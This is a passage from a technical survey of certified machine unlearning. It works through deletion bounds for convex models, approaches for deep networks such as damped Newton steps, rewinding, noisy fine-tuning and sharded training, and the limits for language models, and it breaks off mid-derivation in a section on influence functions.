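The table shows how the proof bounds this leftover gradient. H̄ is the average Hessian of J′ along the step from w* to w⁻, L bounds the gradient of each record's loss, and γ bounds how fast the second derivative of that loss changes. The feature vectors have length at most 1.

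| Line of the proof | Premise it uses |
|---|---|
| ∇J′(w*) = −g | the model sits at the minimiser, so ∇J(w*) = 0 |
| ∇J′(w⁻) = −g + H̄H⁻¹g = (H̄ − H)H⁻¹g | the Hessian is invertible, which λ > 0 guarantees |
| ‖H̄ − H‖ ≤ γ(n−1)‖H⁻¹g‖ | curvature changes slowly |
| ‖H⁻¹g‖ ≤ 2L/(λ(n−1)) | every eigenvalue of H is at least λ(n−1), and ‖g‖ ≤ 2L |

The bound ‖g‖ ≤ 2L uses the first premise again: at the minimiser, the penalty's gradient balances the data's, so λ‖w*‖ is at most L. Combining the lines gives

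‖∇J′(w⁻)‖ ≤ 4γL²/(λ²(n−1))

For logistic regression, L = 1 and γ = ¼ are valid constants. With λ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the leftover gradient has length at most 0.01 after the update, compared with at most 2 before it, so the update shrinks the worst case by a factor of 200. Dividing these bounds by λ(n−1), which is about 1,000, shows that the old model is within 0.002 of the retrained minimiser and the updated model is within 0.00001. With λ = 0.01, the bound on the leftover gradient rises to 1, and the update only halves the worst case.

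### Hiding the leftover

The direction of the leftover gradient can still reveal something about the deleted record. To hide this information, Guo and colleagues add a random linear term bᵀw to the loss during training, where b is a vector of Gaussian noise. At the updated model, the gradient of the perturbed loss on the remaining data is a short vector u, so the model is the exact minimiser for those data with b − u in place of b. Retraining gives the exact minimiser with a fresh b. Telling the two models apart therefore requires distinguishing b − u from b, and the length of u is at most the bound above.

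This argument separately requires the minimiser to be unique. Because each b determines exactly one minimiser, similar distributions over b produce similar distributions over models. If a loss had several minimisers, the distribution of b would not determine which one training returns.

The proof has a gap because it treats u as independent of b. In fact, u depends on the trained model, which depends on b. Later methods avoid the problem by adding fresh noise after the update.

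The required standard deviation of b is the bound on u, multiplied by √(2 ln(1.5/δ))/ε. The gradients left over from successive deletions add up, so the company has to choose in advance how large a total the noise should cover. In the example with λ = 0.1, 100 deletions leave a gradient of length at most about 1. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, the noise then needs a standard deviation of about 4.4, which moves the minimiser of a model with 100 parameters by about 0.04 at most. Covering the same 100 deletions without any Newton steps would require 200 times as much noise and could move the minimiser by almost 9, when ‖w*‖ is at most 10. Once the accumulated bound exceeds the total the noise was chosen to cover, the company has to retrain.

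In practice, the company can use the actual data to calculate a bound on the leftover. On the task of telling handwritten 3s from 8s, this bound was several orders of magnitude smaller than the worst-case bound. It was still far above the true leftover, so the method retrains earlier than it needs to. One deletion took 0.04 seconds, compared with 15.6 seconds for retraining. Supporting many deletions can noticeably reduce accuracy. For a linear scene classifier trained on features from a fixed public network, supporting more than 10,000 deletions lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%.

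The certificate also holds only against an observer who sees the updated model but not the original, because the difference between the two is H⁻¹g, the deleted record's estimated influence.

### A few gradient steps from the old model

Inverting the Hessian takes time of order d³ for d parameters. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) uses only gradients. After each deletion request, it starts from the current model, takes K steps of gradient descent on the remaining data, and adds Gaussian noise before publishing the result.

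For an average loss that is λ-strongly convex and β-smooth, a step of size 2/(β+λ) multiplies the distance to the minimiser by at most ρ = (β−λ)/(β+λ). Suppose the current model is within r of the old minimiser, and deletion moves the minimiser by at most s. The model then starts within r + s of the new minimiser and ends within ρᴷ(r + s) of it. The value

r = sρᴷ/(1 − ρᴷ)

reproduces itself under this rule, so a model that starts within this distance stays within it through any number of requests. The errors do not pile up as they do with repeated Newton steps.

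The old model is a good starting point for the update because the new minimiser is close to the old one, and there is no other minimiser for the update to approach. Retraining from any start also ends within r of the new minimiser if it runs long enough. The updated and retrained models are therefore at most 2r apart, and noise scaled to 2r hides the difference. With several minimisers, the update could stay near the old model while retraining ended somewhere else. In *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024) call the unique minimiser an "anchor point" in their version of the proof. Their theorem does not require convexity, but it requires a unique minimiser and an algorithm that provably gets close to it.

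The time saved is modest. With L = 1, λ = 0.1, β = 1 and n = 10,000, s = 4L/(λn) = 0.004, because Neel and colleagues allow the dataset to shrink to half its size. Twenty steps per deletion keep r at about 0.00007. Retraining from a point at distance 10 takes 59 steps to get that close, about three times as many, and this advantage grows only with the logarithm of n.

The method also creates a security risk because it keeps a secret, noiseless copy of the model as the starting point for the next request, and the certificate does not cover this copy. Neel and colleagues also analyse a version that stores only the published, noisy model, but it needs enough extra steps to recover from the noise. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, they add an L2 penalty. A stronger penalty reduces the noise but pulls the model further from the best fit. For these losses, their techniques do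 not seem to give a useful method without a secret copy.

Drawing fresh noise for each published model gives a (2ε, 2δ) guarantee even against an observer who sees the models before and after a deletion. The deterministic Newton update lacks this protection.

### How many deletions a model can absorb

*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues) defines deletion capacity as the largest number of records that a method can delete while keeping the expected loss on new data within 0.01 of the best possible, even if an adversary chooses the records. No method can have a capacity above some fixed fraction of the dataset, because deletion itself can bias the data. Suppose 1,000 people each flip a coin and 500 get heads. If 100 of those 500 withdraw their data, the share of heads falls from 0.5 to 0.44, even if the deletion is perfect.

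Their method takes one Newton step for the whole batch and then adds Gaussian noise. The step ends within a distance proportional to m²/n² of the retrained minimiser, which gives a capacity of at least order n/d^(1/4). Relying on differential privacy and ignoring the requests gives a capacity of order n/√d. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) proves matching upper and lower bounds for that approach. For d = 10,000, the two capacities are proportional to n/10 and n/100.

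Allouah and colleagues used gradient descent with added noise to remove the dependence on d. In *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026) found an error in the earlier accuracy analysis and proved a corrected bound on the excess loss on new data. The bound is of order 1/n + (m/n)², which still does not involve d. Ignoring constants, about a tenth of the data can be deleted if an excess loss of 0.01 is tolerable.

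Retraining has the same rate, and Regehr and colleagues show that approximate deletion can hardly improve on it. The best possible excess loss is of order

1/n + (m/n)²·e^(−2ε/(d+2))

up to a factor that depends on β/λ. With d = 100 and ε = 1, the exponential is 0.98. Reducing it to ½ takes ε ≈ 35, which allows some outcomes to be 10¹⁵ times likelier under one distribution than under the other. At any useful ε, then, approximate deletion can save computing time but not improve accuracy by much.

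Sekhari and colleagues estimate that retraining is faster than their deletion method once m⁵d² exceeds λ⁴n²ε, where m is the number of deletions. With λ = ε = 1, d = 100 and n = 10,000, that happens at about seven deletions, ignoring constant factors.

Their method does not need the training data at deletion time, but it needs the Hessian, a table of d² numbers. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) show in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that the trained model and the deleted records are not always enough to work out the correct model after deletion. The datasets {2, 4} and {2, 3, 4} both have mean 3, but deleting the 4 should change the mean to 2 in the first and 2.5 in the second. This problem arises even though squared error is strongly convex and the mean is its unique minimiser. The company therefore has to store extra information about the people whose data it may later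 delete.

### As many parameters as records

Most of these bounds shrink as n grows because λ stays fixed. Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, point out that this fails when d grows in proportion to n. If the feature vectors have length about 1, the total curvature from the data stays constant in a typical direction, and a total penalty of λn with λ fixed would far outweigh it. The total penalty must therefore stay constant too, so λ must be of order 1/n. The Newton bound 4γL²/(λ²(n−1)) then grows in proportion to n.

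Deletion can still be certified in high dimensions. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee that holds for all but a small fraction of randomly drawn datasets, rather than for every dataset, and Pandey and colleagues do the same. Zou and colleagues still assume a convex loss and a strongly convex penalty, so the minimiser remains unique.

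The two groups disagree about how many Newton steps deletion takes because they define indistinguishability differently. In Zou and colleagues' logistic regression experiments, one step misses the retrained minimiser by a distance of order 1/√n, even for a single deletion. They conclude that one step is not enough and that two are, as long as the number of deletions stays bounded. Pandey and colleagues prove that one is enough. Zou and colleagues allow no slack δ, so hiding an error of size r takes noise of length about dr/ε. Pandey and colleagues require only that the updated and retrained models be as hard to tell apart as two normal distributions with unit variance and means ε apart, which Gaussian noise of length about √d·r/ε achieves.

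With d = n = 10,000, ε = 1 and r = 0.01, the noise has length 100 under the first definition and 1 under the second. For a typical feature vector of length 1, this noise changes the prediction score by about a hundredth of its length, which is about 1 under the first definition and 0.01 under the second. The number of deletions must also grow more slowly than n^(1/3) in the analysis by Zou and colleagues and n^(1/4) in the one by Pandey and colleagues, so neither covers deleting a constant fraction of the data.

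### Atypical records

Some records are harder to delete than others because they require a larger update H⁻¹g, which uses up more of the deletion budget. When Guo and colleagues ranked the handwritten digits by the size of this update, oddly shaped 3s and 8s had the largest updates and typical ones had the smallest.

The constant L limits this effect for logistic regression, but least-squares regression has no such constant because its gradient grows with the error. Suppose we estimate a mean from 999 values near 0 and a single value of 1,000,000. The minimiser is about 1,000. Deleting the extreme value moves it to near 0, so retraining from 0 starts close to the answer, while updating the old model starts about 1,000 away. Allouah and colleagues prove that one record can put the old minimiser at any distance from the new one, and that deletion can then take longer than retraining. The minimiser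 is still unique in these cases, but the gradient is not bounded. An attacker could plant such records and then request their deletion to waste a company's computing time.

The proposed remedy is a more robust form of training. At each step, and separately for each parameter, the algorithm discards the f largest and f smallest of the records' gradients and averages the rest. Extreme records therefore have little influence, and the trained model ends near the minimiser for the remaining data, whichever f records the company later has to delete. In a linear regression on 1,000 synthetic records, deletion could take ten times as long after ordinary training as after robust training.

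The theorem allows f to be at most a third of the dataset, and less when β/λ is large. For β/λ = 100, the limit is about 2.4%. The company also has to choose f before any requests arrive, and the model it uses in the meantime no longer minimises the loss on its training data.

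## Certificates that data has been deleted from a deep network

For a convex model, a deletion certificate works because training with and without a record produces nearly the same parameters. Two training runs of a deep network can produce very different parameters even on identical data, so the proof no longer has a single model to compare against. Some alternative methods bound the distance between the updated and retrained models without assuming a unique minimiser, or return to an earlier stage of training where the two runs were still close. Others change what the certificate compares, or fully retrain on a small part of the data.

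### Damped Newton steps

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, adapt the Newton step that deletes records from linear models. That step inverts the Hessian, which in a network can have zero or negative eigenvalues. They therefore add λ times the identity matrix to it, which is called damping:

w⁻ = w* − (H + λI)⁻¹∇F′(w*)

Here w* is the trained model, F′ is the average loss on the remaining data and H is the Hessian of F′ at w*. The damping λ must exceed the absolute value of every eigenvalue of H. The method also keeps the weights within a ball of radius C during training and retraining.

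Let v* be the retrained model and H̄ the average Hessian along the segment between w* and v*. If the gradient of F′ is zero at v*, then its gradient at w* is H̄(w* − v*), and

w⁻ − v* = (H + λI)⁻¹(H + λI − H̄)(w* − v*)

Two models in the ball are at most 2C apart. If the Hessian changes by at most M per unit of movement, H and H̄ differ by at most MC. With λ_min for the smallest eigenvalue of H, this gives

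‖w⁻ − v*‖ ≤ 2C(λ + MC)/(λ + λ_min)

The argument holds for whichever minimum retraining reaches. But wherever H has a zero or negative eigenvalue, the fraction (λ + MC)/(λ + λ_min) is at least 1, so the bound is at least 2C. Leaving the model unchanged already gives a bound of 2C, so the Newton step does not improve the certificate.

For a CIFAR-10 network with C = 20, the trivial bound on the distance to the retrained model is 40. Zhang and colleagues calculated bounds of 390 with damping λ = 10 and 43.8 with λ = 10,000, while the true distances were 26.18 and 26.17. Damping of 10,000 shrinks the unlearning step almost to nothing, so the original and retrained models must already have been almost that far apart.

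Hiding a distance of 43.8 with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ requires adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 212 to every parameter, in a model whose whole weight vector has length at most 20. Zhang and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.001 for this network to preserve its accuracy, then calculated the resulting guarantee. Across their experiments, they report ε between 100 and 5,000 for δ between 0.1 and 1. At ε = 100, an event can be about 3 × 10⁴³ times more likely under one distribution than under the other. Even these values depend on guesses, because nobody can compute the curvature constants of a real network. Zhang and colleagues set M and the smoothness constant to 1 and λ_min to 0, and acknowledge that the resulting guarantee can be imprecise.

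After 1,000 CIFAR-10 images were deleted, the network still classified 87.8% of them correctly, compared with 88.0% before deletion and 82.7% after retraining. A membership inference attack, which is an attempt to determine whether a record was in the training data, did no better against the updated network than against the retrained one. This result is evidence about one attack, and the formal guarantee adds very little to it.

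### Rewinding to a checkpoint

*Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) uses the training trajectory as its reference. The company trains for T gradient steps, saves the model at step T − K, and adds Gaussian noise to the final model before using it. To delete m of the n records, it loads the saved model, takes K steps on the remaining data, and adds fresh noise. When K = T, this is full retraining.

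To see why this helps, imagine a retraining run that starts from the same initial weights. During the first T − K steps it uses slightly different data from the original run, so the two drift apart. After the rewind both use the same data, and each further step multiplies the gap by at most 1 + ηβ, where η is the step size and β the smoothness constant. If L bounds each record's gradient and m is much smaller than n, the final gap is at most about

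(2mL/(βn))·((1 + ηβ)ᵀ − (1 + ηβ)ᴷ)

where T and K are exponents. The proof needs a common starting point, but no minimum of any kind.

The bound reaches zero at K = T, but for a non-convex loss most of the fall happens only when K is very close to T. The table shows how many steps the company must repeat to halve the noise needed without rewinding, for η = 0.01 and β = 10. The first row also assumes curvature of at least λ = 1.

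| Loss | Factor per step | Steps to repeat out of 100 | Steps to repeat out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | 0.99 | 38 | 69 |
| Convex | 1 | 50 | 500 |
| Neither | 1.1 | 93 | 993 |

Under strong convexity, a fixed number of repeated steps is enough, no matter how long the original training was, but without convexity, the company can skip only the first seven steps.

The descent method of Neel and colleagues starts from the final model instead, so it depends on the loss having a unique minimiser. A general loss can have several minima, and extra steps from that model may converge to one that the deleted data helped determine.

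In *Descend or Rewind?*, Mu and Klabjan extend both methods to stochastic gradient descent. For strongly convex losses, descending gives the tighter guarantee because its proof bounds the root-mean-square distance between the models. The proof for rewinding bounds only the mean distance, and turning that bound into a certificate takes far more noise. But even with strongly convex losses, the randomness of the gradients leaves an error that more descent steps cannot remove, and retraining can be faster than descending if the initial weights happen to lie near the optimum. For non-convex losses, they prove a theorem only for rewinding.

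Their experiments show the difference too. In a network that predicts the length of hospital stays, rewinding moved the weights towards the retrained model. Descending moved the weights away from both the original and the retrained model, and improved predictions on all the data, including the deleted patients. In a larger network that classifies faces, descending hardly changed anything. Rewinding made the network worse on the deleted people, but did not bring its weights noticeably closer to those of the retrained model.

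Mu and Klabjan estimated the constants β and L by sampling, which can miss the true maximum. For the hospital network, their estimates were β ≈ 0.21 and L ≈ 0.59, with η = 0.01 and about 1% of the data to delete. Training took 78 epochs of about 46 mini-batches, or about 3,600 steps. If each mini-batch counts as a step in the theorem, the bound on the gap is still about 80 after the company repeats 74% of the steps. A guarantee with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ would then need noise of about 400 per parameter, but the main comparisons used noise of 0.01.

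Rewinding reliably saves time. For the face classifier, with 11 million parameters, training took 4.57 hours and repeating 19% of it took 0.91 hours. The damped Newton method is less predictable. Zhang and colleagues found it more than ten times faster than retraining, but in Mu and Klabjan's tests on the hospital data it took 294 seconds, compared with 266 seconds for the original training.

If nobody saved a checkpoint, the company can reconstruct one by solving each gradient step backwards. To find the previous model from the current model u, it minimises −F(x) + ‖x − u‖²/(2η) over x. When η is below 1/β, the second term outweighs any curvature of F, so the problem is strongly convex and its unique minimiser is exactly the previous model. In practice, errors accumulate, and reconstruction became unstable beyond about half of the run.

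### Langevin unlearning

A noisy training process can have a single long-run distribution even when its loss has many minima. Langevin unlearning, which Chien and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses this fact. It adds Gaussian noise at every gradient step during both training and deletion, and keeps the weights within a bounded set.

In the earlier one-parameter loss with two competing minima, f(w) = (w² − 1)²/4 + tw, changing one of the n examples can move the global minimiser by about 2. But a long noisy run with very small steps produces w with probability density proportional to exp(−f(w)/τ), where τ grows with the noise. Changing the example alters f(w) by only 2w/n, so if w is confined to the interval from −2 to 2, no probability changes by more than a factor of exp(8/(nτ)). For n = 10,001 and τ = 0.01, this gives ε ≈ 0.08 with δ = 0, so the distribution barely changes even when the minimiser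 jumps.

That distribution is hard to reach. A run that starts in one bowl has to cross a ridge of height ¼ by chance, which takes a time of order exp(1/(4τ)). For τ = 0.01 that is about 7 × 10¹⁰, or 7 × 10¹² steps of size 0.01. More noise shortens this time but spreads the weights more widely around each minimum.

For general non-convex losses, the guarantee requires a known smoothness constant and an isoperimetric condition, which limits how severe such bottlenecks can be. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) concludes that these requirements restrict the method mainly to smooth convex tasks such as logistic regression. Chien and colleagues describe their non-convex bound as "not tight enough to be applied in practice" because it depends exponentially on several training settings.

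### Noisy fine-tuning with clipping

Koloskova and colleagues need no smoothness constant at all, because they obtain every bound by clipping. Their method first shrinks the trained model to length at most C₀. It then takes T steps on the remaining data:

w ← w − η(clip(g) + λw) + ξ

Here g is the gradient, clip(g) shrinks it to length at most C₁, λ is the strength of an optional L2 penalty, and ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Ordinary fine-tuning follows, without clipping or noise.

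The proof compares this procedure with the same procedure started from a model that never saw the deleted records. The two starting models are at most 2C₀ apart after clipping. Clipped gradients differ by at most 2C₁, so without the penalty each step adds at most 2ηC₁ to the gap, instead of multiplying it. The noise at each step hides part of the gap, and hiding an equal part at every step is cheapest. Theorem 4.1 in the paper gives, for λ = 0,

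σ² = 9 ln(1/δ)(C₀ + C₁ηT)²/(ε²T)

With C₀ = 1, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and step size η = C₀/(C₁T), the bracket is 2 and σ is about 20.4/√T, or 2.0 for T = 100 and 0.20 for T = 10,000. A refined calculation in the appendix, combined with a sharper conversion to ε and δ, lowers σ to about 1.6 and 0.16.

The noise added at each step shrinks as T grows, but over T steps independent noise accumulates to a standard deviation of σ√T, which is 20.4 per coordinate for every T, or 16.2 with the refined calculation. By comparison, the original model has length at most 1, and the clipped gradients together can move it by at most 1 more. Adding noise only once, directly to the clipped model, requires a standard deviation of 9.7, so spreading the noise over many steps leaves the final model noisier.

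The theorem's proof uses only the lengths of the two starting weight vectors, so its bound also holds between the trained model and one whose weights are all zero. If the trained model almost always reaches some accuracy after the noisy steps and fine-tuning, then at ε = 1 the all-zero model must reach the same accuracy with probability at least 1/e, or about 37%. A certificate this strong hides one person's record by hiding nearly everything the network had learned. Noise scaled to 2C in the damped Newton method does the same.

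At each step, the penalty multiplies the current weights by 1 − ηλ. This reduces the noise accumulated from earlier steps, but it shrinks the original model by the same factor.

In the experiments, Koloskova and colleagues deleted 10% of CIFAR-10 from a network with 20,000 parameters. Their method and its alternatives took the following numbers of epochs to reach a given accuracy:

| Accuracy | Retraining | Noise added once | Noisy fine-tuning with clipped gradients |
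|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

In one run plotted in the paper, accuracy fell almost to zero during 30 noisy steps, then overtook retraining after about one epoch. The paper takes this as a sign that the procedure keeps useful information from the original model. The run's settings make this doubtful. With η = 0.01 and λ = 50, every step halves the weights, so after 30 steps the original model, clipped to length 20, contributes a vector of length at most 0.00000002. The clipped gradients contribute at most 0.2, and the noise has length about 41. Fine-tuning from fresh noise of the same size would show whether the original model helps.

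The noise in these experiments also appears too small for the stated guarantee of ε = 1. The refined bound gives ε ≈ 7 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for the plotted run, and about the same for several other settings in the tables. Reaching ε = 1 would take more than five times as much noise. The alternative that adds noise once does use enough for ε = 1, so the comparison is biased towards the new method.

A variant clips the model itself to length C₂ before adding noise at each step. Each step multiplies δ by a fixed factor, which is about 0.127 when ε = 1 and the noise has standard deviation 2C₂. Six steps then reduce δ from 1 to about 0.000004. The standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate is again larger than the length of the whole clipped model.

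### Two standards of comparison

The methods offer different guarantees because they compare the updated model with different things. A denotes the training algorithm, U the deletion procedure, D the data and Z the deleted records.

| Standard | The updated model must be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from |
|---|---|
| Retraining | A(D∖Z), a model trained without Z |
| Same procedure | U(A(D∖Z), D∖Z, ∅), a model trained without Z and then put through the deletion procedure with nothing to delete |

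Guo and colleagues used the retraining standard for linear models, and Mu and Klabjan use it for rewinding. The damped Newton method and noisy fine-tuning use the same-procedure standard, which Mu and Klabjan call weaker. Koloskova and colleagues treat both standards as cases of one definition, which requires only that some procedure without access to the deleted data Z could have produced a nearly indistinguishable model.

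A method that meets the retraining standard, including when there is nothing to delete, also meets the same-procedure standard with ε doubled and a somewhat larger δ, because both models being compared are close to A(D∖Z), the model retrained without the deleted data. Meeting the same-procedure standard does not guarantee meeting the retraining standard. For example, a procedure that discards the model and returns random weights meets the same-procedure standard perfectly, but its output does not resemble a trained network.

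A company can make the two standards coincide by running every model through the deletion procedure, with an empty list of deletions, before its first release. "Training" then means both stages. The company must store a private copy of the model from before this step, because later deletions start from it. In *Rewind-to-Delete*, Mu and Klabjan therefore call the same-procedure standard "weaker yet technically equivalent".

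A person who asks for deletion mainly cares whether someone who sees the new model can tell that her record was once in the training data. Both standards limit this equally at the same ε and δ, because in both the reference model is trained without her record. Later fine-tuning on other people's data cannot weaken the protection.

The retraining standard hides that a deletion took place, while the same-procedure standard does so only if the company runs the procedure on every model from the start. The retraining standard also guarantees that the remaining users get roughly the model they would have had without her data, whereas the same-procedure standard allows a much worse one. A worse model hardly matters for her privacy, but allowing it means there is no guarantee that deletion is better than starting again.

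Neither standard protects a deleted person from someone who kept a copy of the old model. In the face experiment, Mu and Klabjan ran one attack that used only the new model and another that compared it with the old one. They scored each attack by how often it ranked a deleted person's photograph above a stranger's, so 0.5 is chance. When the new model was produced by full retraining, the first attack scored 0.50 and the second 0.81. They warn that such attacks also pick up differences between the two groups of photographs, which may explain part of the second score. Still, the old model was trained on the deleted faces, and no later procedure can remove that information from a copy someone has kept.

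### Retraining one shard

Bourtoule and colleagues avoided these approximations with SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The company divides the data at random into shards, trains a separate network on each, and combines the networks' predictions, for example by majority vote. When someone asks for deletion, it retrains only the network whose shard contained that person's record.

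The other networks never used the record, and the retrained one starts afresh without it. If the assignment to shards did not depend on the records, the whole collection therefore has the same distribution as one trained by the same method on the remaining data. It meets the retraining standard exactly, with ε = δ = 0 and no added noise. The argument does not require training to converge to a minimum, so it applies to any network and any training algorithm.

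Slicing saves further work. Within a shard, training starts on one slice of the data and adds the others in turn, saving a checkpoint before each addition. To delete a record, the company can restart from the last checkpoint saved before the record's slice was added. This resembles rewinding but needs no noise, because the record had no influence on that checkpoint.

The savings almost disappear when many people request deletion at once. With 20 shards of equal size, one deletion requires retraining one network. Twenty random deletions affect about 13 shards on average, and 60 deletions affect about 19. Each network also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which can reduce accuracy, and every prediction requires running all 20 networks. Zhang and colleagues consider exact methods unsuited to large models and to batches of deletions for reasons like these.

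Exactness also requires that deletion requests do not depend on the trained networks. Suppose people ask for deletion only when the network for their shard came out badly. The company then replaces bad networks and keeps good ones, so the collection is better than a freshly trained one and has a different distribution. Anyone who could see the networks might use this difference to learn something about the requests.

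### Language models

As of 2026, most unlearning for language models has no certificate, and none of the experiments above certifies unlearning in a language model. The damped Newton method needs second derivatives, and the original version of rewinding needs gradients over the full dataset. Mu and Klabjan describe both as computationally intractable for large models. Their stochastic version of rewinding avoids full-dataset gradients, but its bound for non-convex losses still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

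The noise added to the weights is a further obstacle, because its length grows with √d, where d is the number of parameters. For a model with seven billion parameters, √d is about 84,000. To keep the noise no longer than 1 at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a company would have to prove that deletion moves the weights of such a model by at most about 0.0000025. Koloskova and colleagues list this dependence on model size among the limits of their method, and in their experiments they train at most tens of thousands of parameters.

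Mu and Klabjan tried rewinding, without noise or a certificate, on Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. They fine-tuned it for three epochs on a set of instructions, then tried to remove the mathematical ones. They used BLEU, a word-overlap score, to measure how closely the model's answers to those instructions matched the reference answers. The score was 0.158 before removal and 0.094 for a model fine-tuned without the mathematical instructions. Rewinding by one epoch gave 0.101 and rewinding by two gave 0.102, so more rewinding did not bring the score closer to 0.094. Training the final model for one more epoch, without rewinding, gave 0.104.

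A certificate becomes more realistic when the private data affects only a small part of the model. Koloskova and colleagues froze an image network already trained on public data and trained a small three-layer network on its outputs. A deletion certificate for the small network then covers the whole system, because the frozen part was not trained on the private data. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, their method reached 60% accuracy in 32 epochs, only slightly faster than the 34 that retraining took. A company could do the same with a public language model and a small set of additional weights trained on customers' documents. It could also split the documents into shards and train a separate set of weights on each, which would allow exact deletion. Neither approach covers the public model's training text.

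The certificate that comes with differentially private training weakens as more records are deleted. If it protects one record with some ε, it protects a group of k records only with kε. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, a model with this protection for a group of just 0.5% of the data never exceeded 20% accuracy, even with ε = 50 for the group.

Much of the work on language models aims to remove a topic rather than a record. Eldan and Russinovich, for example, tried to make a model forget the Harry Potter books. None of the certificates above would establish that a model had done so. They compare the model with one trained on all the other documents, and if those documents summarize and quote the books, a model retrained without the books would still learn the story.

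## Influence functions: what they assume and what they compute in a network

To find which training examples affected a prediction, a developer could remove each example in turn, retrain, and see how the prediction changes, but 55,000 examples would require 55,000 training runs. An influence function estimates all of these results from a single trained model. Statisticians developed the technique from the 1970s onwards, mostly for small linear models. It uses almost the same calculation as the Newton step that Guo and colleagues used to delete records. Their deletion method came with an error bound, but influence estimates for deep networks have none, so their accuracy depends on whether the formula's premises hold.

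### Deriving the formula

Let F be the average loss on n examples, w* its minimiser and z the example to remove. Subtract t·ℓ(w; z) from F and let t rise from 0 to 1/n. At t = 1/n the example has no weight left, so minimising the result is the same as retraining without z. Write w(t) for the minimiser at each t. The gradient is zero there:

∇F(w(t)) − t∇ℓ(w(t); z) = 0

Differentiating this equation with respect to t gives

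(∇²F(w(t)) − t∇²ℓ(w(t); z))·w′(t) = ∇ℓ(w(t); z)

At t = 0 the second term in the bracket disappears, which leaves w′(0) = H⁻¹∇ℓ(w*; z), where H is the Hessian of F at w*. If w(t) keeps moving at this rate until t = 1/n, the model without z is

w(1/n) ≈ w* + (1/n)H⁻¹∇ℓ(w*; z)

The effect on the loss of a test example follows from the chain rule:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n)∇ℓ(w*; z_test)ᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(w*; z)

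A positive value means that removing z would increase the test loss, so z was helpful. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought this formula to modern machine learning. They compute the vector H⁻¹∇ℓ(w*; z_test) with an iterative method, without forming the inverse Hessian. Each training example then requires one gradient and one dot product.

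The inverse Hessian makes the formula more than a measure of similarity. In a logistic regression that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, Koh and Liang found that many training images with the same label as the test image were harmful. Without the inverse Hessian, the formula makes every training image of a 7 look helpful for recognising a test image of a 7.

The approximation can be close, as it is when estimating a mean. With ℓ(w; z) = (w − z)²/2, the minimiser is the mean and the curvature is 1. Suppose 100 numbers have mean 0 and one of them is 10. The gradient of its loss at w* = 0 is −10, so the formula predicts that deleting it shifts the mean by −10/100 = −0.100. The other 99 numbers add up to −10, so the exact shift is −10/99, or about −0.101. The Newton step for deletion is exact here because it uses the curvature of only the remaining 99 terms.

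### The premises

| Premise | Step that uses it | How a network can violate it |
|---|---|---|
| w* is a stationary point | the gradient equation holds at t = 0 | training stops early |
| H is invertible | solving for w′(0) | the loss has flat directions |
| The change is small | replacing the path w(t) by a straight line | a large group of examples leaves at once |
| Retraining ends at w(1/n) | treating w(1/n) as the retrained model | the new run reaches a different minimum |

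The third premise can fail even for a mean. If 50 of the numbers are 10 and the other 50 are −10, removing all the 10s moves the mean from 0 to −10, but the formula predicts −5. Adding the second-order term in t changes the prediction to −7.5, which is closer. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) developed second-order estimates for groups of examples. In linear models, these correlated better with the true effects than first-order estimates did.

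The derivation also differentiates the loss twice, which is impossible at a kink, and ReLU networks have kinks. Koh and Liang tested the formula on a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss max(0, 1 − s) has the same kind of kink at s = 1. When they set the derivatives at the kink to zero, the formula greatly overestimated the influence of examples. With a close, smooth approximation of the loss, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.95.

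### What convexity adds

Influence functions do not require convexity, although many papers say they do, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues call a misconception. The derivation depends only on F near w*. If the gradient is zero at w* and H is invertible, the implicit function theorem guarantees a single smooth path of stationary points through w* for small t. If w* is a local minimum, the nearby points on the path are local minima too. The formula therefore predicts how that minimum moves, whatever the loss looks like elsewhere.

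The formula can fail even when the objective is strictly convex. The function w⁴ is strictly convex, but its curvature at the minimum is zero. If an example contributes a slope of 1 at that point, reducing its weight by t moves the minimiser to that of w⁴ − tw, which is (t/4)^(1/3). Removing one of n = 1,000 examples corresponds to t = 1/n and moves the minimiser by 0.063, far more than a shift of order 1/n. The rate w′(0) is infinite. Strong convexity excludes such cases because it requires positive curvature at the minimum.

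Strong convexity also guarantees that retraining ends at the same minimum wherever it starts. In the earlier loss with minima near −1 and 1, the formula correctly predicts how far the minimum near 1 moves when one example changes. This prediction describes the retrained model only if the new run also ends near 1, and a run that starts at −0.5 ends near −1. No calculation from local derivatives can predict such a jump, which Li, Li and Chen (2025) call a "basin hop" in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*.

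### Flat directions and damping

The two-parameter network abx shows what happens when H is not invertible. Give it 100 training examples, all with x = 1, whose targets average 1. Apart from a constant, the average loss is still (ab − 1)²/2, so the minimisers form the curve ab = 1. Suppose one of the targets is 11. At (1, 1) the gradient of that example's loss is (−10, −10) and every entry of the Hessian is 1. A predicted shift (p, q) then has to satisfy only one equation:

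p + q = −0.1

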